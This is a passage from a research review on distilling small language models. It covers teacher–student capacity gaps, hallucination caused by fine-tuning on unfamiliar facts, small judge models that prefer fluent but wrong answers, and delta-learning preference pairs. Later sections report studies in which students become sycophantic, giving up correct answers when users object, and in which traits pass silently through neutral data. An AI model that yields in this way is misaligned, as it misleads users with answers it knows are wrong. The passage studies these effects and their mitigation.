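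Li and colleagues also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the quality of the reasoning but removes the extra correct solutions that a stronger teacher can supply. Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore let each teacher contribute all its correct solutions. They also moved to 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers far outperformed the students. They counted a result as a capacity gap when the weaker teacher produced the better student at the smallest sizes and lost this advantage as students grew.

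Distillation from teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters reliably helped on 11 tasks, and the gap appeared in eight of them. With two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one writing short reasoning and the other long, the gap appeared in only two of ten. The paper describes the effect as inconsistent, although eight of eleven is a large share. Most results came from a single run on about 100 test questions, and when the researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds, no gap held up across all three.

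Where the teachers differed widely in accuracy, the more accurate teacher's students were better than the other's or about as good. Most of this advantage came from having more correct solutions to train on. On the two tasks where the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, its advantage largely disappeared once both teachers supplied solutions to the same problems. This benefit may not carry over to value judgments, which have no answer key for counting or filtering a teacher's correct replies.

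Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TeacherGRPO*, treat the gap between teacher and student as a serious obstacle and adapt the teacher to the student. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter teacher to match the probabilities of its 0.5-billion-parameter student. On questions about calendar dates, the teacher's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.8% in 80 steps. Students distilled from the half-adapted teacher reached 38.5%, but those from the fully adapted teacher reached only 29.0%, because it had picked up the student's mistakes.

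TeacherGRPO uses reinforcement learning instead. The teacher writes several answers to each question, and training rewards it for correct answers and for wording to which the student also assigns high probability. The second reward applies first to the tokens on which the two models differ most, then gradually extends to the rest. A length penalty applies mainly to routine steps, where both models have low uncertainty about what comes next.

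Across four reasoning benchmarks, the 0.5-billion-parameter student averaged 33.1% before distillation, 39.2% after ordinary distillation and 45.5% with the adapted teacher. A 270-million-parameter student averaged 17.2%, 24.1% and 27.1% in the same three conditions. The teacher also became slightly more accurate, from 67.9% to 69.4% in the larger pair, but that change seems too small to explain the student's gain. On competition mathematics, where these students are very weak, the same method added less than one point for either student.

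Simpler ways of making the material easier also helped. On two of the benchmarks, the larger student averaged 34.9% after ordinary distillation. Dropping the hardest tenth of the examples raised this to 38.2%, and using an intermediate teacher with 1.5 billion parameters raised it to 38.1%. TeacherGRPO reached 42.7%.

The two 2026 papers are compatible. A stronger teacher's extra correct answers can outweigh the difficulty of copying them, and the same teacher can help even more if it writes in a way the student can follow. Both papers measure only whether the final answer is right, so they do not show what a student learns to write when it fails to absorb its teacher's reasoning.

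### Style is easier to copy than knowledge

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's and rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal or better.

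The researchers measured how closely the small models' style matched ChatGPT's. Since ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, they compared two of them to find how close a match to expect.

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
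| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The small models did not gain factual knowledge by imitating ChatGPT. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Some of this drop may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match and the imitators had learned to answer conversationally. But on most of the benchmarks tested, including coding and general knowledge, more imitation data improved scores little or lowered them. In one example, an imitator explains a machine learning method with the same structure as ChatGPT, an opening paragraph followed by a list and a summary, but its explanation is completely wrong while ChatGPT's is mostly correct.

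This result could have occurred even if the students were large enough to store the facts. The same models improved to 22 and 27 on Natural Questions after training on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers. In the conversations, almost every answer demonstrates the style, but a given fact may appear only once. The compression account predicts the same outcome, because a rule such as "write a list, then a summary" is short and improves prediction on thousands of answers, while a single fact improves it on one or two.

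The imitators learned some behaviour that people would describe in terms of values along with the style. They wrote less toxic text as their training data grew, because they had learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT does. A student can reproduce the recognisable form of a refusal without weighing the harm in a request. Kundu and colleagues' small reward models had a similar limit, recognising open harmfulness but missing implied ambition.

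Since 2023, developers have often trained students on long written reasoning, which they can check against known answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares a 7-billion-parameter student of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the mathematics model it started from, and with a version of that model trained by reinforcement learning. Distillation added patterns of reasoning that the original model lacked, while reinforcement learning added nothing beyond what the original could already do. The student started from a model without instruction training, which may be why it improved so much while Kajitsuka and colleagues' students mostly got worse.

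Another change is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. The student then gets feedback on its own mistakes, which a fixed set of teacher answers may not contain.

Small models still sometimes imitate form. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before distillation and wrongly afterwards. In reasoning tasks, some students reached the right intermediate answer, wrote a phrase such as "Wait, let me verify", and switched to a wrong one. When the teachers continued from the same partial answers, they stayed correct 89% to 95% of the time. The students seem to have copied the form of checking without the ability to check.

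### Training answers that need knowledge the student lacks

Sometimes the teacher's answer depends on a fact the student model has not learned, such as the Jewish custom about flowers. The student cannot derive that answer from the prompt, but training still pushes it to give the same answer.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that the model learns a "blind guess" for such cases. It is the one distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss over all the unfamiliar training examples, when the model cannot tell them apart:

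P_unf = the P that minimises Σ loss(P, label_i), summed over the unfamiliar examples

Researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions, each with a different training set. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model gave the right answer a low probability. In the first set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, they were split evenly between B and C. On new questions, both models favoured the right answer when the question was familiar. As questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

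The same thing happened with "I don't know". Kang and colleagues trained a model with that label on the unfamiliar training questions, and it gave that answer more and more often as new questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with the label on the same number of randomly chosen questions, gave the answer about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Reinforcement learning produced defaults too, and here the reward determined which one. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. For a model that knows nothing about a question with four options, guessing is worth

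0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. The model abstained when abstaining had no penalty.

Kang and colleagues found the same behavior in reward models they trained to predict whether an answer was correct. If the unfamiliar answers in training were all correct, the model rated new unfamiliar answers as correct, and if they were all false, it rated new ones as false. When a judgment is beyond a reward model's capacity, the model may therefore still give a confident score, the one that similar cases received in training.

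Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked what such training does to the knowledge a model already has. They put each factual question to a PaLM 2 model many times, with different example questions in the prompt, and classed the fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions was highest, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. With longer training, accuracy followed a simple rule:

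accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning to answer with a known one raised it. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had known best, down from 95.6% at the earlier stopping point.

The best training set consisted of facts that the model sometimes got right. Training on it gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for facts the model always got right. This fits the experiments on difficult preference pairs, where examples of medium difficulty seemed to be the most useful.

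### Whether lost knowledge means a full memory

Gekhman and colleagues' result might reflect a limit on storage, with new facts pushing out old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested this possibility, mainly on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

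The model learned all the invented facts in both cases, even when there were a million. With a million realistic names, its accuracy on real facts it had known fell by 39 percentage points. With the random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. If the model had forgotten old facts only because it ran out of capacity, both sets should have caused about the same loss.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. They also made intermediate names by replacing parts of the realistic ones with random characters. Forgetting after 10,000 new facts rose with the names' similarity to those of real cities, from 2.1 points for random identifiers to 3.8 and 7.2 for the intermediate names and 10.3 for the fully realistic ones.

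They argue that this also counts against the idea that models merely learn a habit of guessing, since every version of the experiment trained the model on the same number of unknown facts. The experiment does not rule out a narrower form of that idea, in which the model learns to guess a country for anything that resembles its training examples. More realistic names would then also cause more errors on real cities. Kang and colleagues' result concerns questions the model never knew the answers to, so it does not depend on what makes a model forget.

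The researchers prevented most of the forgetting without using a larger model. They kept a copy of the model from early in training and penalised later versions for departing from the copy's probabilities. On real facts, this cut forgetting from about 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that loses knowledge during fine-tuning therefore may not have reached its capacity.

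### How a student could learn to hedge

These experiments are the closest evidence on whether a small model learns to hedge when a judgment is too subtle for it. It can learn to hedge if the training answers are hedged in the cases it cannot follow, but it learns to guess confidently if those answers are confident. Size matters indirectly, because more of the cases are unfamiliar to a smaller model.

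A model that learns to hedge can be more accurate on the questions it answers but get fewer questions right overall. Gekhman and colleagues relabelled the unknown half of a training set with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions, with 61.8% accuracy on those, compared with 43.0% when it had learned to answer everything. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%, but right answers also fell, from 43.0% to 36.3%, because the model had stopped answering some questions it would have got right. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes in its review of such training that it can leave a model abstaining too often or still inventing answers.

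A strong teacher hedges on questions that it can't answer reliably, so its hedges miss many of the questions that a weaker student can't answer. When the student copies the teacher's plain answers to those questions, it is trained to answer them without hedging. *KARL* (2026) notes that labels such as "I don't know" do not transfer efficiently from one model to another, because each model has its own limits of knowledge and developers have to probe each one separately. *Distillation Traps and Guards* reports that students pick up the teacher's overconfidence, and that they then invent facts where their own knowledge runs out.

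All these experiments used questions with right answers, so any conclusion about value judgments is an extrapolation. Suppose the teacher hedges whenever another person's feelings are hard to read, as in "she may be afraid of being a burden". A student that cannot tell when feelings are hard to read could learn to put "may" into any reply about feelings, followed by the most common concern. If the teacher usually recommends counselling in such cases, the student would recommend it by default.

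Kang and colleagues' comparison with randomly placed labels suggests that we can find out what such a student has learned by checking where it hedges, not just how often. If it hedges mainly in situations it judges poorly, hedging is its default for cases it cannot follow. If it hedges just as much in situations it judges well, it has more likely copied a habit of style.

### Small judges trained on strong verdicts

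A small model can also learn to give verdicts. In 2023, several groups trained judge models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and reported that they judged nearly as well as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them, including on evaluations they had not been trained for. One of the four, JudgeLM-7B, had trained on GPT-4's verdicts. On its own test set, it agreed with the labels 82.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for a later version of GPT-4.

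The researchers then used LLMBar, a test with one set of ordinary answer pairs and four adversarial sets. In the adversarial pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other is wrong but looks better, for example because it is more fluent or detailed.

| LLMBar test set | JudgeLM-7B (%) | PandaLM-7B (%) | Auto-J-13B (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 93.5 |
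| Adversarial: Neighbor | 23.1 | 16.5 | 20.9 | 64.2 |
| Adversarial: GPTInst | 26.1 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial: GPTOut | 46.8 | 42.6 | 46.8 | 76.6 |
| Adversarial: Manual | 28.3 | 26.1 | 23.9 | 75.0 |

A judge that had learned nothing would be right about half the time. JudgeLM was wrong on 77% of pairs in the first adversarial set, so it must have relied on something in the answers that led it to the wrong choice. A score this far below chance is evidence of a shortcut, whereas a score near 50%, like JudgeLM's 46.8%, could come from guessing.

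The score also gives a rough idea of how strong the shortcut is. If a judge follows appearances on a share s of the pairs and is right at a rate a on the rest, its accuracy on these sets is (1 − s) × a. For an accuracy of 23.1%, s is 54% if the judge guesses on the rest and 71% if it is right on 80% of them. We can't tell from the score alone which estimate is closer, but unless the judge does worse than guessing on the rest, it followed appearances on more than half of these pairs.

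Huang and colleagues report that JudgeLM learned from GPT-4's verdicts, PandaLM from GPT-3.5's and Auto-J from human annotators'. All three judges failed in the same direction, so a quirk of one teacher is unlikely to be the cause. GPT-4 was right on 64% to 77% of the adversarial pairs, which is also evidence against JudgeLM having faithfully copied its preferences, although JudgeLM's labels came from an earlier version of GPT-4. The most likely explanation is that the better-looking answer usually is better in ordinary training data, so a judge could match most labels without checking whether an answer did what the user asked.

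Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias may also come from language modelling itself, since a model trained to write fluent, detailed text may come to prefer it. As evidence, they report that a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small model that does not generate text, beat JudgeLM on all four adversarial sets, scoring between 26.9% and 55.3%. But they say the classifier was fine-tuned "on LLMBar", so it may have had an advantage over JudgeLM.

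### What twenty times more parameters added

Huang and colleagues trained three judges on JudgeLM's data and measured their accuracy on JudgeLM's test. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes its verdict scored 82.4%, another that outputs its verdict as a classification scored 82.2%, and DeBERTa, a classifier about twenty times smaller, scored 81.3%.

The three students also made similar decisions, although one was a small classifier and another was twenty times its size. On an agreement score from 0 to 100, each pair of students scored between 83 and 85, while their agreement with GPT-4 was about 65. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a general language model into a classifier for one task.

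The students may agree so closely because they share a shortcut, or because they learned the sound part of the teacher's judgment and ignored its random errors. GPT-4 agreed with the test's own labels at only 73 on the same scale, even though GPT-4 also produced those labels, so its verdicts are not very consistent between versions. The adversarial pairs make a shortcut the better explanation.

The result shows that a model with a few hundred million parameters can learn the patterns needed to score about 82%. GPT-4 itself scored 84.2%, so even a student that copied its judgment perfectly could hardly have stood out on this test, and we can't conclude that the larger students had no use for their extra capacity. Testing whether the 7-billion-parameter models could have learned more would require data in which those patterns fail.

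The students also lost some of the flexibility that general models have. Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J to judge only whether answers contained invented facts. It was right on 58.3% of question-answering items, and on 59.6% with its normal instructions, which did not mention facts. GPT-4 scored 72.5%. A judge like this would not give separate verdicts on honesty and kindness just because a developer asked for them. Sorensen and colleagues' students judged single values well, but every training example had named the value.

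The small judges did better when the harm was overt. On pairs that tested safety, JudgeLM chose the safer answer 82.5% of the time, compared with 98.8% for GPT-4. The probabilities behind JudgeLM's verdicts also made many of its mistakes predictable. On the half of the safety pairs where those probabilities were most concentrated, it was 95.1% accurate. When Huang and colleagues passed the less certain half of all cases to GPT-4, average accuracy over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% GPT-4 reached alone.

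### Small judges in 2026

The judges in that study are three years old, and both the underlying models and the training data have improved since. Small judges now fail somewhat differently. In the tests of newer reward models, even one with 0.6 billion parameters had no general preference for long answers, which would have been surprising in 2023.

The gap between easy and adversarial pairs remains, however. In 2026, Liu and colleagues' ordinary reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters were right on about 90% of easy pairs but only 41.3% and 49.8% of hard ones. These pairs differ from LLMBar's, so the scores do not measure progress since JudgeLM.

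By a rough calculation, the larger model relied less on style than the smaller one but was hardly better at judging content. The calculation assumes that style always favours the better reply in the easy pairs and the worse one in the hard pairs, and that a model judges each pair by either style or content. The share of pairs a model judges by style is then the difference between its scores on the easy and hard pairs, which is 50% for the smaller model and about 41% for the larger. Both models are right on about 83% of the pairs they judge by content.

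But as with hedging in the two Qwen3 reward models, the same scores could arise if the shortcut were equally strong in both models and the larger one separated good content from bad by a wider margin.

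## Preference pairs made by strong and weak models, and the transfer of sycophancy

The small judges learned from verdicts given by a strong model or a person. Delta learning, the method behind many of the *Olmo 3* pairs, needs no verdicts, because the chosen reply always comes from the larger of two models. Since no one judges the individual replies, the student can learn any consistent difference between the two models, including how readily each one gives in to a user.

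### Gains from two weak teachers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a student can surpass both of its teachers if one teacher is better than the other. The researchers tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had finished supervised training. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen replies, and one with 1.5 billion wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the student's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the better teacher scored only 57.5. The same student reached 63.0 when trained on the original Tülu 3 data, for which much larger models wrote the replies and GPT-4o judged them.

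The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers and style can affect the result. Excluding that benchmark, the student still gained 4.4 points on average. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9.

The gap in quality between the teachers mattered more than how good they were. The student's gains grew with the gap until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Two datasets made the student worse. Both paired chosen replies from a 72-billion-parameter model with rejected replies from models of 32 or 14 billion. The researchers suspect that some rejected replies were better than the student's own, and that DPO was making the student less likely to write them.

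Delta learning also works for reasoning, according to *Decomposing the Delta* (2026). DPO that preferred a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's worked about as well as training on checked solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. But labels based on model size are less reliable for reasoning than for agentic tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares these labels with an answer key, using the minority of pairs in which the key rated one answer above the other. The larger model's answer was better in 84.5% to 89.1% of these pairs on agentic tasks, but in only about two-thirds on reasoning tasks.

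An experiment with bold headings shows how such a difference affects a model trained with DPO. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections per answer before training. The researchers trained copies of it on replies with two or three sections each.

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate replies with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
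| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation made the model's replies more like the ones it was trained on. DPO pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected replies, far beyond any reply in the data, until it turned almost every word into a heading. A student can therefore end up with much more of a trait than the teacher that wrote its chosen replies.

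The researchers also proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. Let α_c, α_r and α_0 be the cosines of these angles for the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers, and it helps when

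(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × (overlap between the student's errors and the teachers' difference)

In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to zero for most pairs of teachers. The theorem therefore explains why occasional wrong labels do little damage. It is less reassuring about a trait that differs between the two teachers on every prompt, because DPO reinforces that trait along with the difference in quality.

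### How two fixed generators give away the label

Curci and colleagues calculated how well such a trait predicts the label. Suppose the larger model uses a list in 80% of its replies and the smaller one in 30%. If the two models write independently, 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs have a list only in the chosen reply, and 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% have one only in the rejected reply. The remaining 38% are ties. A student that prefers lists and guesses on ties matches the label in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs.

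In general, if the chosen and rejected models show a feature at rates p_c and p_r, that student's accuracy is

p_c(1 − p_r) + ½[p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r)] = ½ + ½(p_c − p_r)

When p_c is the smaller rate, the student does better by preferring replies without the feature, so the best accuracy from the feature alone is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|. This result holds without Curci and colleagues' assumption that the two replies are independent. Pairs in which both replies or neither reply has the feature contribute equally to p_c and p_r, so the share of pairs with the feature only in the chosen reply, minus the share with it only in the rejected reply, always equals p_c − p_r.

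The formula doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more of them from the same two models doesn't make the shortcut any less accurate. An average over a whole dataset can also hide the shortcut. Suppose the larger model uses a certain marker in 90% of its mathematical answers and 10% of its other answers, while the smaller model does the reverse. If half the prompts are mathematical, both models use the marker half the time overall, and the formula gives 50%. But a student that distinguishes mathematical prompts from the rest can still reach 90%.

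Using many generators weakens the shortcut, because the model that uses more lists sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. The shortcut remains if stronger models generally use more lists.

Real pairs of models differ a great deal in such features. When Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters answered the same prompts, the larger model's reply was longer 81.5% of the time. For two OLMo 2 models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, the figure was only 47.7%. Yet on school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only the formatting features of the replies, without their length, could separate chosen replies from rejected ones. It scored 83% for an OLMo 2 pair, where guessing gives 50%, and 100% for another pair.

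Curci and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 student. The student gained an average of 4.80 points across four benchmarks when trained on its original preference data, which contained replies from many models and verdicts from a judge. When single pairs of models wrote new replies to the same prompts and the labels were based on model size, the student lost an average of 0.14 points. Across the students they trained, the share of training pairs that the student ordered correctly was about 27% higher with single model pairs, so the students were learning to predict the labels without becoming more capable.

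The two datasets differ in both their judge and their number of generators. To separate these causes, the researchers drew replies from nine models and ranked the models by benchmark scores, without a judge. Compared with single pairs, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 student and from 0.82 to 2.00 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student, but did not rise for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. The judged data still gave much better results.

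These results conflict with *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where single pairs were enough to produce large gains. The smaller students don't seem to explain the conflict, since Mistral's model also gained only 0.14 points from single pairs. The two papers used different prompts, teachers and benchmarks, and nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters.

### A student that learned to give way

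In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced sycophantic agreement, a trait that the formatting of a reply does not reveal. After a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, the user objects with a line such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The sycophantic agreement rate is how often the model then switches to a wrong answer. The researchers used 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, and 11 objections, none of which named another answer.

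OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model gave way 12% of the time after supervised training, 32% after DPO, and 33% after the reinforcement learning that followed. The DPO data contained about 125,000 delta learning pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, and about as many pairs in which a GPT model had judged replies from a pool of 23 models. Training on the judged pairs alone raised the rate to 21%. Training on the delta learning pairs alone raised it to 38% according to the detailed results, or 35% according to the main text.

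Blank and colleagues also tested a different student, Tülu 3. Training on its developers' own DPO data, which came from many models and a judge, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the two Qwen3 models wrote new replies to the same prompts, the rate rose to 27.0%.

The data contained almost no examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.93% of chosen replies and 6.41% of rejected ones. By Curci and colleagues' formula, a student that relied only on visible agreement would match 50.2% of the labels, and only by preferring replies that disagreed. When just one of the two replies endorsed a false belief, that reply was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

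The increase came largely from the contrast between the chosen and rejected replies. Imitating the chosen replies alone raised the rate only to 21%. Six other methods that train on the contrast gave rates of 32% to 45%, although the one that reached 45% left many answers unreadable.

### The teachers' sycophancy or their strength

Qwen3-32B gave way 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%, a ratio of 22.5 before rounding. Blank and colleagues suspected that the student had learned this difference. They trained 15 more students from the same OLMo 3 model on replies from other pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates, ln(s_C/s_R), accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

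The logarithm comes from DPO itself. Suppose someone sees two replies, a and b, and must guess which one the chosen model wrote. If p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected models give to a reply, the best guess is

P(a is chosen) = p_C(a) p_R(b) / [p_C(a) p_R(b) + p_C(b) p_R(a)] = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r(y) = ln[p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

The score that best explains the labels is therefore the log of the ratio between the two teachers' probabilities. Blank and colleagues substitute the teachers' sycophancy rates for these probabilities. This substitution is a large step, because the training prompts contain almost no objections from users, so the data rarely include either teacher's response to one.

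The table gives the results for eight of the teacher pairs, with each teacher's own rate in brackets. The student's rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Chosen replies from | Rejected replies from | Student's rate after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3 32B (13.6) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | 5.1 |
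| OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3) | Qwen3 4B (6.7) | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7) | Qwen3 14B (5.3) | 6.6 |

In most model families, the larger model is also more sycophantic, so the student could be learning either trait. In OLMo 2, the smaller model is more sycophantic, so pairs from that family can distinguish the two possibilities. The student became more sycophantic when the smaller model wrote the chosen replies, as the researchers' explanation predicts.

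The last two rows go against it. Qwen3's 4- and 14-billion-parameter models have nearly the same sycophancy rate, so the student's rate should have changed little whichever of them wrote the chosen replies. Instead, it doubled when the larger model wrote them and halved when the smaller one did. Over all 16 pairs, including the original, the rules "the rate rises if the chosen model is more sycophantic" and "the rate rises if the chosen model is larger" are each right 14 times. The student seems to pick up something that stronger models usually have more of, perhaps a readiness to revise an answer, which the teachers' sycophancy rates only partly measure.

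Reversing the original labels lowered the student's rate to 0.6%, but the lower rate did not reflect sound judgment. The student's accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice. When Blank and colleagues used objections that named a specific wrong answer, the student gave way 81.7% of the time.

### Why filtering failed

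Blank and colleagues compared the model's internal activations before and after DPO to find a direction associated with sycophancy, then removed the 60,000 preference pairs that pointed most strongly along it. This did not reduce sycophancy, which suggests that the increase was not caused by a few thousand bad pairs. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

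They also looked for pairs that carried more sycophancy. They scored each pair by how much an added instruction raised a model's probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. The instruction was "You yield to social pressure", followed by a sentence on changing disputed answers. With OLMo 3's own training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made the student no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did.

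The amount of data mattered more than the choice of pairs. The student's rate was 14.3% after 10,000 random delta learning pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. One would expect this if each pair carried a very weak trace of the difference between the teachers. It also means that even a careful spot check of the data would probably miss the problem.

In November 2026, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, repeated the experiment and changed the training instead of the data. They found a direction in the model's activations that separates replies that give in from replies that hold firm. Steering the model along this direction could move its rate anywhere from 0% to 90%. During DPO, they added a penalty that grew with the influence of this direction on the margin between the chosen and rejected replies:

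loss = DPO loss + λ × average of (influence of the direction on the margin)²

With the best version of this penalty, the 7-billion-parameter student kept nearly all of DPO's benchmark gains, and its sycophancy stayed near the level before DPO. The penalty also worked for students with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering did only about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but loses some of the gains.

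Blocking the sycophancy did not reduce the benefit, so the 7-billion-parameter student evidently had the capacity to learn the useful part of the difference without it, but ordinary DPO did nothing to separate the two. Fel and colleagues derived the direction from the same kind of quiz and objection that they used to measure sycophancy, so the penalty may not prevent other forms, such as flattery in personal advice.

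### How much sycophancy comes before DPO

Other tests show a much smaller effect of DPO. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test three open models after each stage of training. The first challenges correct answers with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The second checks whether a model adopts the opinions of a user who has described their beliefs. The third checks advice on personal and moral problems for excessive validation and similar faults.

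On these tests, DPO raised the OLMo 3 model's scores by only 2.2 to 4.0 points, from starting scores between 60.5% and 83.9%. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, did not become more sycophantic on any of the three tests, although its preference data also included pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. In all nine comparisons, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward.

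Blank and colleagues' appendix suggests how both findings can be right. DPO made the OLMo 3 student much more likely to abandon an answer when the user merely expressed doubt. When the user suggested a wrong answer instead, the student gave way 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, so there was little room for an increase.

The closest evidence on value judgments comes from *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from the training of 30 models. Each test describes an action, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. They insert a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had given it, then have the user disagree, and compare the result with what happens after a neutral remark.

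In most of these models, the tendency to yield was present before any instruction or preference training. In OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, the tendency jumped late in pretraining, when its developers added data containing instructions. Before they added the data, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict by 24 percentage points. After 2,000 steps with the data, it raised the chance by 59 points. Later training raised or lowered the average, usually modestly.

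Preference training largely determined which verdicts a model would abandon. Huang and Cai used other checkpoints to predict where a finished 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model yielded most. They first used a checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added its pattern of yielding. Adding the pattern removed 85% of the remaining error when the checkpoint came from the model's own DPO stage, but only 19% when it was a related model with the same base but different later training. Two models with the same average rate of yielding can therefore yield on quite different moral questions, and a change in DPO data could alter a student's judgments without changing its average score.

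### Subliminal learning

The transfer of a trait through data that do not visibly contain it resembles subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for an animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and trained a student model on the numbers, and the student acquired the preference.

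Cloud and colleagues' theory applies when the teacher and student start from the same parameters. Suppose fine-tuning moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. Its outputs on some input then change by about JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each parameter. A student that takes one small step of size η towards those outputs, under a squared-error loss, changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

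Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative for any input, so even training on numbers can move the student towards the teacher's preference. If the student started from different parameters, its J would differ from the teacher's and the overlap could have either sign. In experiments, Cloud and colleagues mostly found no transfer between such models.

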